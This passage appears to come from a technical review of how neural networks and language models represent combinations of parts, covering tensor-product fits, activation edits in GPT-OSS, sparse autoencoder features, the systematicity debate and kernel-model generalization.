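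4. For inputs not used in the fitting, put the equation's output in place of the network's own encoding, run the rest of the network, and count how often the entire output is correct.

The last step is needed because a close numerical match could still miss details that affect behaviour, and a looser one could preserve them. Zhang and McCoy fitted the equation to six recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of numbers. On average it accounted for 94% of the variation in the encodings, yet the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time, so most of what the equation left out was evidently unnecessary for the task.

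McCoy and colleagues began with recurrent networks that reverse lists of up to six letters. One half of the network compresses the list into 64 numbers, and the other writes out the reversed list from those numbers alone. All ten copies they trained reversed new lists without error. In every copy, the substituted codes produced the right output at least 99.98% of the time with bidirectional roles, which give a letter's place counted from both ends. Roles counted from the right did nearly as well. Roles counted from the left did poorly, which makes sense because the reversed list starts with the rightmost letter. Giving every letter the same role also did poorly.

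The researchers then trained four types of network to copy a list of letters, reverse it, or interleave letters from its two ends. With bidirectional roles, average accuracy was above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 0.973 in the other. When they trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, so that the original order didn't matter, a scheme with a single role for all letters worked reasonably well. The method therefore does not find order in every network.

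### Seven language models

A language model produces a separate vector for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) at each layer, so no single vector obviously encodes a sentence. McCoy and colleagues used the vector for the full stop, the first token at which the model has processed the whole sentence. They took it from five layers in each of seven models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b.

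They first trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's vector. Counting only word-for-word matches, its accuracy was perfect on sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", typically above 85% on lists of three to five nouns, and typically above 50% on more complex sentences. They then gave the decoder the equation's vectors instead. Accuracy stayed perfect on the simple sentences and was similar on the lists.

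The decoder did better on the complex sentences with the substitutes than with the real vectors, even though it had trained on the real ones. Its accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.96 for the middle layer of GPT-OSS. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors have the role-filler structure in a noisy form, and that the equation supplies a clean version. The decoder must have learned to use something like that structure, or the clean version would not have helped. But the equation also starts from the correct words and positions, so it can restore information that the full stop's vector has lost. High accuracy therefore does not show that the language model's own vector contains everything in the equation. It also does not show that the language model uses this structure, because the decoder was a separate network.

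### Editing GPT-OSS while it works

To test whether a language model relies on such structure, McCoy and colleagues used GPT-OSS, whose weights OpenAI has published. They gave it six tasks in four domains: arithmetic, logic (choosing the conclusion of a syllogism), computer code (predicting what a function returns) and language (turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question). They fitted one equation for each of the model's 25 layers and used the equations to replace every vector for the part of the prompt that varied. GPT-OSS then generated its answer from the substitutes.

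In the scheme that worked best on all six tasks, each token's vector holds that token and all the earlier ones, with task-specific roles such as "second letter of list x". GPT-OSS's accuracy with its own vectors was 0.76 on syllogisms, 0.94 on passives and above 0.96 on the other tasks. With substitute vectors built this way, its accuracy was within 2.36 percentage points of those figures on every task. Schemes in which each vector held only its own token did worse, so the network's vectors evidently carry information about several words.

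The equation also predicts how to edit one part of an input. For "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", researchers can subtract the vector for "clever" as the subject's adjective and add the one for "clever" as the object's adjective. The network should then respond as if its input were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In the present-tense task, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98% of the time. Moving a prepositional phrase worked 89.2% of the time and moving a relative clause 95.8%, although the relative clauses also required changing a verb from singular to plural. Across 31 types of edit, with 100 trials of each, the average success rate was 90.3%.

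These edits changed the vectors of every token expected to carry information about the moved word. When the researchers edited only the word's own vectors, swapping one word for another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own vectors and its role across the vectors of many tokens.

An edit might succeed just by changing a word's position, without affecting its grammatical role. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits that both move an adjective from fifth to eighth place. In one sentence, "popular" moves from a phrase attached to the subject to the object itself. In the other, it moves from the object to a phrase attached to the object. If only word order mattered, the two edits would be interchangeable. Edits worked at least 94% of the time on the kind of sentence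 they were meant for. When swapped, they nearly always failed in sentences with prepositional phrases, but worked up to 61% of the time in some sentences with relative clauses. GPT-OSS is therefore sensitive to grammatical structure here, though some edits seem to act partly on word order.

### Could each pair have its own code?

All of these results are consistent with a code that has a separate, unrelated vector for each word in each role. Such a code is also a sum over word-role pairs, so it would pass the additivity test if the researcher took the pairs as the parts. For instance, under either account, the code for Q M Z minus the code for Q S plus the code for V S gives the code for V M Z. The edits would also work under either account, since they only subtract one pair's vector and add another's.

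The same is true of several results in which Zhang and McCoy derive familiar interpretability methods from the equation. In one, they added the difference predicted by the equation to a language model's activations to change the subject of a sentence from "actor" to "linguist". Across layers and words, the effects correlated at 0.9998 with those of the standard method, which copies activations from a second prompt. A table with a separate vector for each pair would predict that difference just as well.

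Zhang and McCoy object that having a separate code for every word in every grammatical position would require far too many codes. This is a good argument when applied to a whole language, but it is weak here because these experiments use small vocabularies. Twenty-six letters in six positions need only 156 codes.

The fitted equation can itself become such a table. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, each pair can have its own cell in the grid, and *W* can assign any vector to that cell. McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs when fitting the equation. For example, the fitting data might include A in other positions and other letters in first position, but never A in first position. As with the withheld blue circle, the equation can predict the missing vector only if the network combines letters and positions by a consistent rule.

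The baseline assumes the best case for the separate-code account. If a list contains three withheld pairs, a system could place all the other letters correctly and then guess how the remaining three fit the remaining three places. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to do this, so it would be right one time in six. For *n* withheld pairs, the baseline is 1/*n*!.

During fitting, the researchers also applied a penalty that pushes unneeded entries of the filler and role vectors to zero, which leaves less room for a separate cell for each pair. The table compares accuracy with and without the penalty.

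| Model and task | Withheld pairs | Baseline | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, full stops | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Llama, full stops | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| OLMo, full stops | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS, code | 2 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS, each of the three language tasks | 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

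These figures are slightly favourable, because the researchers used the same examples to choose the strength of the penalty. But on test examples containing several other withheld pairs, accuracy was again well above the baseline in almost every case. The exceptions were GPT-OSS on arithmetic and a Transformer (the architecture behind most language models) trained to interleave letters.

The penalty makes a very large difference for the full stops, probably because without it the equation had memorised pairs that the language models encode by a common rule. A control by McCoy and colleagues provides evidence against the alternative explanation, that the penalty creates the structure it is meant to detect. They ran the method on artificial models whose codes they had specified themselves, and it predicted the withheld pairs when those codes combined roles and fillers systematically, but not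 otherwise.

The held-out test is the strongest evidence here against a purely conjunctive code, though a network could still have some separate codes alongside the systematic ones. The researchers withheld pairs from the equation but not from the network's training, so the results do not show that the network would produce the right code for a pair it was never trained on.

### How much depends on the choice of roles

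DISCOVER, in the form McCoy and colleagues use, needs the analyst to supply the roles, so a poor result may only mean that they were the wrong ones. A good result is ambiguous too, because a richer scheme can always reproduce a simpler one. A network that counts only from the left would pass with bidirectional roles, since the fit need not use the count from the right.

Having more roles does not guarantee a better fit. In the letter experiments, the researchers also tried defining a letter's role by its two neighbours, much like Wickelgren's context-coded speech sounds. This scheme had 729 possible roles, compared with 21 for the bidirectional scheme, but it did worse on copying, reversing and interleaving in every type of network.

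The choice of roles can also change the conclusion about what a network represents. For the full stops after complex sentences, bidirectional roles fitted much better than grammatical ones, even when the decoder's task was to produce a grammatical analysis. In GPT-OSS, with every token included, grammatical roles did best. Zhang and McCoy's sentences cannot distinguish positional roles from grammatical ones, because they all follow the template "the … will … the …", so the second word is always the subject.

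The task-specific roles in GPT-OSS need particular care because the researchers' programs assigned them. In arithmetic, a role could specify that a digit was the second in the expression, that it was negative, and which operators came before it. Roles can legitimately have such internal structure, and *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) shows how to build one role out of a filler and another role. But when a program assigns such a role, it has already done some of the analysis that GPT-OSS would normally do.

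### From a good fit to an explanation

An equation can fit the vectors without showing how the network produces them. McCoy and colleagues say they do not claim that networks calculate tensor products. They also note that all the major alternative schemes for binding fillers to roles are special cases of their equation, so a good fit does not show which one a network uses. The successful edits do show that later computation in GPT-OSS depends on the structure, though the failed edits suggest that it follows the structure only approximately.

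*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) proposes a formal standard for explanations of this kind. It describes a model as a diagram of boxes and wires, where each box computes a function. An explanation must be faithful to every box, meaning that someone could use it to rebuild each function to within a set tolerance. By this standard, DISCOVER explains only part of GPT-OSS. It approximates the vectors at every layer, but it calculates each of them directly from the prompt and does not explain how one layer produces the next.

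Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest faithful explanation. They measure length as the bits needed to describe the diagram and the functions in its boxes, plus a term for how hard those functions are to interpret, which depends on the reader. Their example is a simple classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits per parameter and 16 bits per box or wire. Drawn as a single box, the classifier takes 3 × 16 + 256 × 8 = 2,096 bits to describe. A diagram in which the animal and colour calculations share a component takes 1,824 bits, and one that separates them takes 1,744. Splitting a model further is an improvement only if it saves more bits than it adds to the interpretation term. They have not yet tested the criterion on a trained network.

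DISCOVER's equation, which builds encodings from parts, is not always shorter than a table with a separate vector for each pair of filler and role, as a count of parameters shows. For the letter networks, McCoy and colleagues used filler and role vectors of 20 numbers each. With 26 letters, 21 roles and encodings of 64 numbers, the equation has 26,604 parameters, while the table, plus *b*, would have 35,008. For the lists of nouns, the equation is longer. A table for 300 nouns and 12 roles needs 3,600 vectors, but the filler and role vectors have 300 and 100 entries, so *W* alone contains 30,000 vectors of the same length. The equation becomes shorter only if the fit doesn't need most of those entries, or if the vocabulary grows, because each new noun adds one vector to the equation and twelve to the table.

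## Do sparse autoencoders recover the parts a network uses?

DISCOVER needs an analyst to supply the parts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to search for parts without that help. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and usually interpret each one by looking at the inputs that activate it. They have applied the method mainly to language models, but also to robot policies. The features in the dictionary depend on the autoencoder's training objective as well as on the network, so even a dictionary of readable features may not be an inventory of the network's parts.

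### What the training loss rewards

A sparse autoencoder has two halves, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out as a pair of equations. The encoder computes a strength for every feature from an activation vector *x*, and the decoder uses the strengths to rebuild the vector:

encoder: *s* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

decoder: *x̂* = *Ds* + *c*

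*E* and *D* are matrices of learned multipliers, and *b* and *c* are learned offsets. In the simplest version, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches those features off. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. A common training loss is

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the active features, so it favors using few of them. λ sets how much accuracy training gives up for sparsity. Feature directions must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest features for each input. The loss does not depend on what the network does with the vector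 afterwards.

Suppose a network represents a red triangle by adding a direction for red, (1, 0), to a direction for triangle, (0, 1), which gives (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions rebuilds the vector exactly, with a strength of 1 for each, so the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A dictionary with a single direction for "red triangle", (0.71, 0.71), also rebuilds it exactly, but with a strength of about 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41. Since neither makes an error, the second dictionary has the lower loss. The encoder can compute the combined feature with weights of 1.41 on both entries and an offset of −1.41, which give 1.41 for a red triangle and 0 for a red square or a blue triangle. The feature with the lowest penalty is therefore conjunctive, even though the network has separate codes for red and triangle and would pass the additivity test.

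Combined features need a larger dictionary, however. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes, which need six separate features or nine combined ones. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 or 100. A dictionary with only six combined features has none for three of the nine coloured shapes, so it reconstructs those three less accurately. A larger dictionary can represent every combination, so enlarging it may replace parts with combinations instead of revealing finer parts.

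Combined features also do worse when the strengths of the parts vary independently. If a faintly red triangle has the vector (0.5, 1), the closest point along the combined direction is (0.75, 0.75), which leaves a squared error of 0.125.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature in a smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) that split into three, for letters, digits and encoded characters. Splitting isn't a problem in itself, since it may reveal real distinctions.

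Absorption is more misleading. A general feature stays inactive on cases that a more specific feature covers, even though the general concept applies to them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a network that adds a direction for "pet" to a direction for "dog" or "cat". A dictionary with separate features needs three entries, with two active at a time, while one that combines "pet" with each animal needs only two, with one active at a time. Combining features made the dictionary larger for coloured shapes, but here it reduces both the number of entries and the number active at once, because every dog in the example is a pet. No feature in the combined dictionary is active for all pets.

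Peng and colleagues found a real case in Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns a text into a single vector. The table shows how often the most general feature for an initial "a" was active on inputs with four different beginnings.

| Features in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

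In the 2,048-feature dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the inputs that the general feature missed. Each of their directions contained some of the direction for "a". Someone who relied on the general feature would conclude that the model usually doesn't represent the initial "a" of a word like "about", even though the vector contains that information.

### Taking features apart

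Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries of different sizes describe the same parts. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and then added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error fell, the added feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the feature duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had, so the reconstruction included it twice.

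There were too many combinations to test them all, so the researchers sorted features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new. One responded to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary therefore lacked some information. Other features in larger dictionaries were close to several smaller-dictionary features at once, as a combination would be, since an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.71 to each.

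The researchers looked for combinations directly by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It described 49,152 features using 2,304 "meta-features", with about four active for each. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The rugby feature's meta-features included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. GPT-4o-mini could often identify a feature from descriptions of its meta-features, picking the right one out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The meta-features also resembled the features of a small ordinary autoencoder. Replacing the meta-features with these ordinary features and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

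These results are strong evidence that many features can be divided, but weaker evidence about what their parts are. The meta-features explained only 55% of the variation in the feature directions. The second autoencoder was also trained to be sparse, so its components may be combinations too. The breakdown of "Einstein" also doesn't show that GPT-2 builds its representation of him from "German" and "scientist".

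If features were built from shared parts in a regular way, the same differences should recur between pairs of them, forming parallelograms, as with the coloured shapes. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for these parallelograms among sparse autoencoder features of Gemma-2-2b and at first found mostly noise. They traced part of the problem to irrelevant properties such as word length. Removing these made the parallelograms much clearer in the model's own activations for known word pairs, but they did not show this for the autoencoder's features.

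### Do the effects of several features add up?

A feature that is a combination can still be useful if its effect on the network is predictable. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether the effects of single features predict the effect of several together. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and one token, removed a random subset and ran the rest of the network. They left the rest of the vector unchanged, including the part the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. They recorded one number, such as how much higher the network scored the correct form of a verb than the wrong one.

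They repeated this for 384 subsets per prompt. They fitted a model that gives each feature a fixed effect and sums them on 256 of the subsets, then tested it on the other 128. Their measure, the additivity residual, is the share of the variation in the network's response that the additive model doesn't explain.

Suppose the response is 0 with neither of two features and 1 with either alone. If it is 2 with both, the effects add up and the residual is 0. If it is 0 with both, as in negative patterning, the additive model explains none of the variation and the residual is 1. If it is 3 with both, the response is 50% larger than the sum of the separate effects, but the residual is still only about 0.05. A small residual therefore does not rule out a sizeable interaction.

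The experiment covered Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six tasks, including copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling facts. The median residual for each model and task was between 0.015 and 0.082 in layers 21 to 24. It was between 0.11 and 0.32 in layers 8 and 9, for the tasks measured there. Later layers were generally closer to additive, but the residual for copying in Llama's layer 27 was 0.26.

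Low residuals alone are weak evidence about the features. If everything after the chosen layer were linear, any set of directions would have a residual of zero, and late layers leave less computation in which effects could interact. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them that spanned the same space and had the same sum. The real features had the lower median residual in all 18 combinations of model and task. The gap was wide for verb agreement in Mistral (0.022 for the features against 0.120 for the mixtures) and negligible for comparing numbers in the same model (0.065 against 0.066). The autoencoder's directions evidently suit the network's later computation better than arbitrary ones do. They may not be the smallest parts, though, because a "red triangle" feature could also add its effect to those of other features.

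Adding a term for every pair of features improved the predictions in all 18 settings and raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual responses from 0.978 to 0.996. Single effects alone gave the 0.978, so they were already enough to put most subsets in the right order.

Additivity was much weaker when the researchers added features to steer the network. They used 16 features that earlier work had selected for steering Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and measured how 1,024 combinations changed its accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. On combinations not used for fitting, the additive model left 64% of the variation unexplained and had a rank correlation of 0.59. Including pair terms reduced the unexplained variation to 39% and raised the correlation to 0.78. Adding a feature at one layer changes the input to every later layer, so the features' effects can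 interact. Testing steering features one at a time is therefore a poor guide to their combined effect.

### When a shovel becomes a yellow shovel

Ma and colleagues removed features while keeping each prompt fixed, whereas Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, changed the prompt and recorded which features were active. If features correspond to properties of the object, those active for "shovel" should stay active for "yellow shovel", since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. They confirmed that autoencoders with a large enough dictionary can behave nearly this way on artificial vectors built from 70 known directions.

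They then put 200 nouns into sentences such as "This is a shovel" and added up to five adjectives to each. At the noun's own tokens, they measured

share lost = (features active before but not after) / (features active before)

Typically 20% to 60% of the original features switched off. The share grew with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. The detailed results come from Gemma 3 270M, but the pattern was similar in models of up to 27 billion parameters.

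Absorption could explain this if a feature for a specific kind of shovel replaced the general shovel feature. Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because autoencoders designed to reduce absorption showed similar losses. Designs that always keep exactly *k* features active cannot pass the test, because each newly active feature must displace an old one.

The measure also counts a feature as fully lost when it falls just below its threshold, which may account for many of the losses. With one adjective, about 80% of the lost features that had been active in an earlier layer were close to zero at the noun, and few were strongly negative. Some losses may even be correct. A noun's vector carries information about the words before it, as the edits to GPT-OSS showed, so a feature for "a noun directly after *a*" should switch off when an adjective comes between them. The experiment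 is good evidence against reading the active features as a list of an object's properties, but it doesn't show whether the network itself represents the shovel differently or the autoencoder assigns different features to a stable representation.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that splitting and absorption arise when a dictionary is too small or allows too few active features. They assume that a model builds every vector by adding at most *K* directions from a fixed list of *M* atomic features. They prove that no comparable dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer features per input. A dictionary with fewer entries would need at least 2*K* features for some inputs.

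The proof requires every combination of *K* atoms to occur, with strengths that vary freely. The red triangle example, where one combined feature replaced two, doesn't contradict it, because red and triangle always have equal strength there. Once faintly red triangles appear, the combined feature no longer gives an exact description.

The researchers also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every atom should still recover the most common ones, given the right number of active features. They derive three predictions from this result and test them on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They train dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the vectors for 90 million texts.

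One prediction is that features in a small dictionary should reappear in all the larger ones. Of the 4,096 features in a medium-sized dictionary, 73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a counterpart in each of the five larger dictionaries. Two directions counted as counterparts if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. This threshold is lenient enough to make "red triangle" a counterpart of "red", since their similarity is 0.707. Comparing when features are active is stricter. If all nine coloured shapes are equally common, the activity of a "red triangle" feature has a correlation of only 0.5 with that of a "red" feature. When counterparts had to have a correlation of at least 0.7, 60% of the Gemini features and 66% of the Nemotron features had one in all five larger dictionaries.

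The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts will share features. Between 26% and 59% of the dictionaries' directions matched across five collections of text. For principal components, the main directions of variation in data, the median match rate was 1% and the maximum was 15%.

The remaining prediction is that a general feature lost to absorption as the dictionary grows should eventually come back, because a large enough dictionary should recover both general and specific features. The feature for an initial "a" did come back, as the table above shows. Across letter prefixes, places and biological species, the dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 features did best at every level of generality. The features for prefixes beginning with "a" also became more distinct, with their median similarity falling from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 features to 0.008 in the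 largest. That fits the idea that each had contained part of the general direction and then lost it.

The smaller dictionaries also allowed only 32 active features per text, while the largest allowed 128. When the researchers allowed 128 in every dictionary, the "a" feature no longer disappeared and returned. Too tight a limit on active features may therefore be the main cause of splitting.

All this makes a stable core of features more plausible than the earlier work suggested. But the core may not consist of atoms, because a combination that is common enough in the data could also persist across dictionaries. The researchers have not yet tested the theory on language model activations, which Leask, Ma and Bolik and their colleagues examined.

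### Finding concepts without a list of parts

Even if no dictionary is a unique list of parts, it may help researchers find concepts they had not thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Position*, a paper that shares three authors with the atomic theory, in response to disappointing results. On 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers using autoencoder features did no better than those using the language model's activations directly. In another evaluation, prompting and fine-tuning each steered a model towards a chosen concept better than autoencoder features did.

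In each of those tasks, the researcher starts with a known concept. The paper argues that autoencoders are more useful when the goal is to discover the concept, such as what makes people click on a headline. A researcher trains an autoencoder on vectors for the headlines, selects the features that predict clicks and asks a language model to describe them. It might describe one as "mentions economic inequality". The researcher can then label the headlines for that concept and test whether it predicts clicks, without using the feature again. An unreliable feature may waste some effort, but this test will show if the concept it suggested doesn't predict clicks.

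When researchers know the parts, they can fix them in advance. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) gave each labelled concept its own block of numbers and trained a decoder to rebuild the prompt vectors of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator. They could then change a character's hair from dark to blond in settings where the training prompts had included no blond, blue-eyed characters. The change worked in all the images they inspected, more than 50, though they say the task may be easy and that other details sometimes changed too. The experiment shows that the chosen concepts can be recombined, but the researchers chose them beforehand.

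The defence applies to conclusions that someone can check independently, such as that a concept predicts clicks or that changing it alters a network's answer. These conclusions do not require a complete dictionary or indivisible features, and Leask and colleagues likewise recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. The defence does not apply to counting a network's parts, or to inferring that a concept is absent because a feature is inactive. Finding a "red triangle" feature also does not establish that the network has a conjunctive code for red triangles. To investigate that, a researcher has to apply the additivity test to the network's own vectors.

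## When do networks handle combinations they have never seen?

The additivity test can show that a network's vectors combine codes for parts, but only tests on combinations left out of training show whether the network uses those parts correctly. Long before such tests were common, two critics of neural networks argued that nothing in a network's design would lead it to pass them.

### The systematicity argument

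Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), were arguing against connectionism, the view that neural networks explain how the mind works. Their argument has four steps:

1. Understanding a language is systematic, which means that the ability to understand some sentences brings with it the ability to understand certain others. No native speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book might, because it is possible to learn any line of a phrase book without the rest.
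2. Thought is systematic too. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
3. The explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts, and that each part means the same thing in both. If each thought had its own unanalysed code, systematicity would be a mystery.
4. Nothing about a neural network requires its codes to share parts. A designer can wire one to have both thoughts or only one of them, and the architecture is "utterly indifferent" between these. So connectionism does not explain why minds are systematic.

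Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the second step to animals. They thought that an animal that could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger, though they offered this as a bet, not an experimental result. They also considered separate codes for each word in each role, which McCoy and colleagues tested with withheld pairs. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that a network with such codes could have "John as subject" without "John as object".

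Under this argument, a network could still implement a system of symbols, as a computer's circuits do. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for connectionists. If networks cannot explain systematicity, connectionism fails as a theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing symbols, connectionism offers no alternative to the symbolic theory.

This dilemma is about what explains human thought, not whether a particular trained network behaves systematically. Training may produce systematic behaviour even if the architecture does not guarantee it. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) takes this position, citing Smolensky's proof that networks can have the necessary structure, but adds that systematic behaviour does not come easily to them.

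Compositional codes do not guarantee systematicity either. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa made this point against the symbolic theory, according to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For example, a grammar whose only sentence rule is "John, then a verb, then a noun" would build "John loves the girl" from reusable parts but could not produce "the girl loves John". To account for systematicity, both theories therefore have to explain why a learner acquires general rules rather than restricted ones like this.

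### What a kernel model can add up

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, give such an account for a simple kind of learner called a kernel model. A kernel model turns each input into a vector using a fixed transformation, and training adjusts only the weights of a final sum. The kernel, *K*, is the dot product of two inputs' vectors and measures how similar they are. After training on the examples *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the response to any input *x* is

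*f*(*x*) = *a*₁*K*(*x*, *x*₁) + *a*₂*K*(*x*, *x*₂) + …

where training determines the coefficients *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. Pearce's theory of conditioning has the same form, since it also spreads responses from trained patterns to others according to similarity. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel models, because their internal codes hardly change during training.

Lippl and Stachenfeld assume cleanly separated parts, so that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A red square is then exactly as similar to a red circle as to a blue square. For inputs with two parts, they prove that the response always takes one of these forms:

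trained combination: *f* = value of colour + value of shape + value of the pair

new combination: *f* = value of colour + value of shape

The model can fit any training set because it learns a value for each pair of parts it sees, but it has no such value for a new pair. When inputs have three parts, the model can also use values for any two of them that occurred together in training.

### A missing red square

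Suppose a model has to score coloured shapes by adding one number for colour and one for shape. Red is worth 1, green 0 and blue −1, while a square is worth 1, a triangle 0 and a circle −1. The training set contains only the five objects that are green, triangular or both, so it leaves out the red square, whose correct score is 2.

Suppose an object has a similarity of 5 to itself, 2 to an object that shares only its colour or only its shape, and 0 to anything else. Of the 5, colour contributes 2, shape 2, and the combination 1. The model fits all five training scores with a coefficient of 1/3 for the red triangle and the green square, −1/3 for the blue triangle and the green circle, and 0 for the green triangle. The red triangle, for example, gets 5/3 from itself and −2/3 from the blue triangle, for a total of 1.

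The red square shares its colour with the red triangle and its shape with the green square, so it gets 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. The model has learned that red and square both raise the score, but 4/3 is a third below the correct score of 2. In the model, 2/3 of the red triangle's score comes from the colour red and 1/3 from the combination "red triangle", which the red square doesn't share. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. If the vectors contained nothing specific to combinations, an object's similarity to itself would be 4, the coefficients would be 1/2 and −1/2, and the red square would get 2.

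For tasks like this one, where the values average zero, they derive the fraction of the correct score that the model gives to new combinations:

fraction = *pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*)

*S* is the share of an object's similarity to itself that comes from a single part, here 2/5. *p* is the number of colours that training pairs with every shape, and also the number of shapes paired with every colour. In the example only green and the triangle qualify, so *p* is 1 and the fraction is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. If *p* were 3, the fraction would be 0.86, so seeing more combinations reduces the leak. A deeper transformation can increase the leak, because codes for whole combinations dominate in very deep networks with random weights.

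### A shortcut, and a test on real networks

A kernel model can also learn a rule that depends on context. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, each input has a context and two features, and the context determines which feature gives the correct category. The model can solve the task by learning a value for each feature in each context, as long as training includes those pairs of feature and context.

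A network may instead learn a shortcut that fails on new combinations. In the hardest version of the task, training leaves out every case where the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. In the remaining cases, always answering 1 in the first context and 2 in the second is right two-thirds of the time. All the models received the same cleanly separated inputs, but some relied on this shortcut and memorised the exceptions. These models scored 0% on the missing cases, where the shortcut is always wrong, while models whose codes gave more weight to pairs of parts scored 100%.

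Lippl and Stachenfeld tested whether ordinary deep networks behave this way by training them on both tasks with images placed side by side. Convolutional networks received handwritten digits, while residual networks and vision Transformers received photographs. An equation with values only for individual parts and for combinations seen in training predicted the networks' responses well. In the addition task, the networks' scores for new combinations were roughly proportional to the correct scores but too small. They were closer to the correct scores when training included more combinations and when the images were further apart. In the convolutional networks, moving the images apart made the internal code less specific to combinations. In the context task, the networks did better than chance on the two easier versions and worse than chance on the hardest.

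The experiments did not fully match the theory. Distance had only a slight effect in vision Transformers, and one training set produced a larger error than expected. The theory predicts the direction of these effects in deep networks but sets no limits on their size. The experiments did not include language models.

### Fitting every case is not enough

A network that connects its inputs directly to its output can only add strengths, so it cannot learn negative patterning. One unit in between is enough to change that. Let *A* and *B* be 1 when a cue is present and 0 when it is absent:

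hidden unit: *h* = max(0, *A* + *B* − 1)

response: *A* + *B* − 2*h*

The hidden unit is active only when both cues are present, so it acts as Wagner and Rescorla's configural cue. With enough hidden units, a network can fit any finite set of cases. A network that succeeds at negative patterning is therefore not purely additive, but it may not have learned a rule it could apply elsewhere.

Leaving the compound out of training is not enough to test whether a network has learned a rule. If a kernel model with the similarities used above learns to respond to A alone and to B alone, but not when both are absent, its response to the compound is about 1.18, which is higher than its response to either cue alone. An animal that had never met the compound might also respond strongly, and it would have no reason not to. A fair test needs a rule that the network could learn from other combinations.

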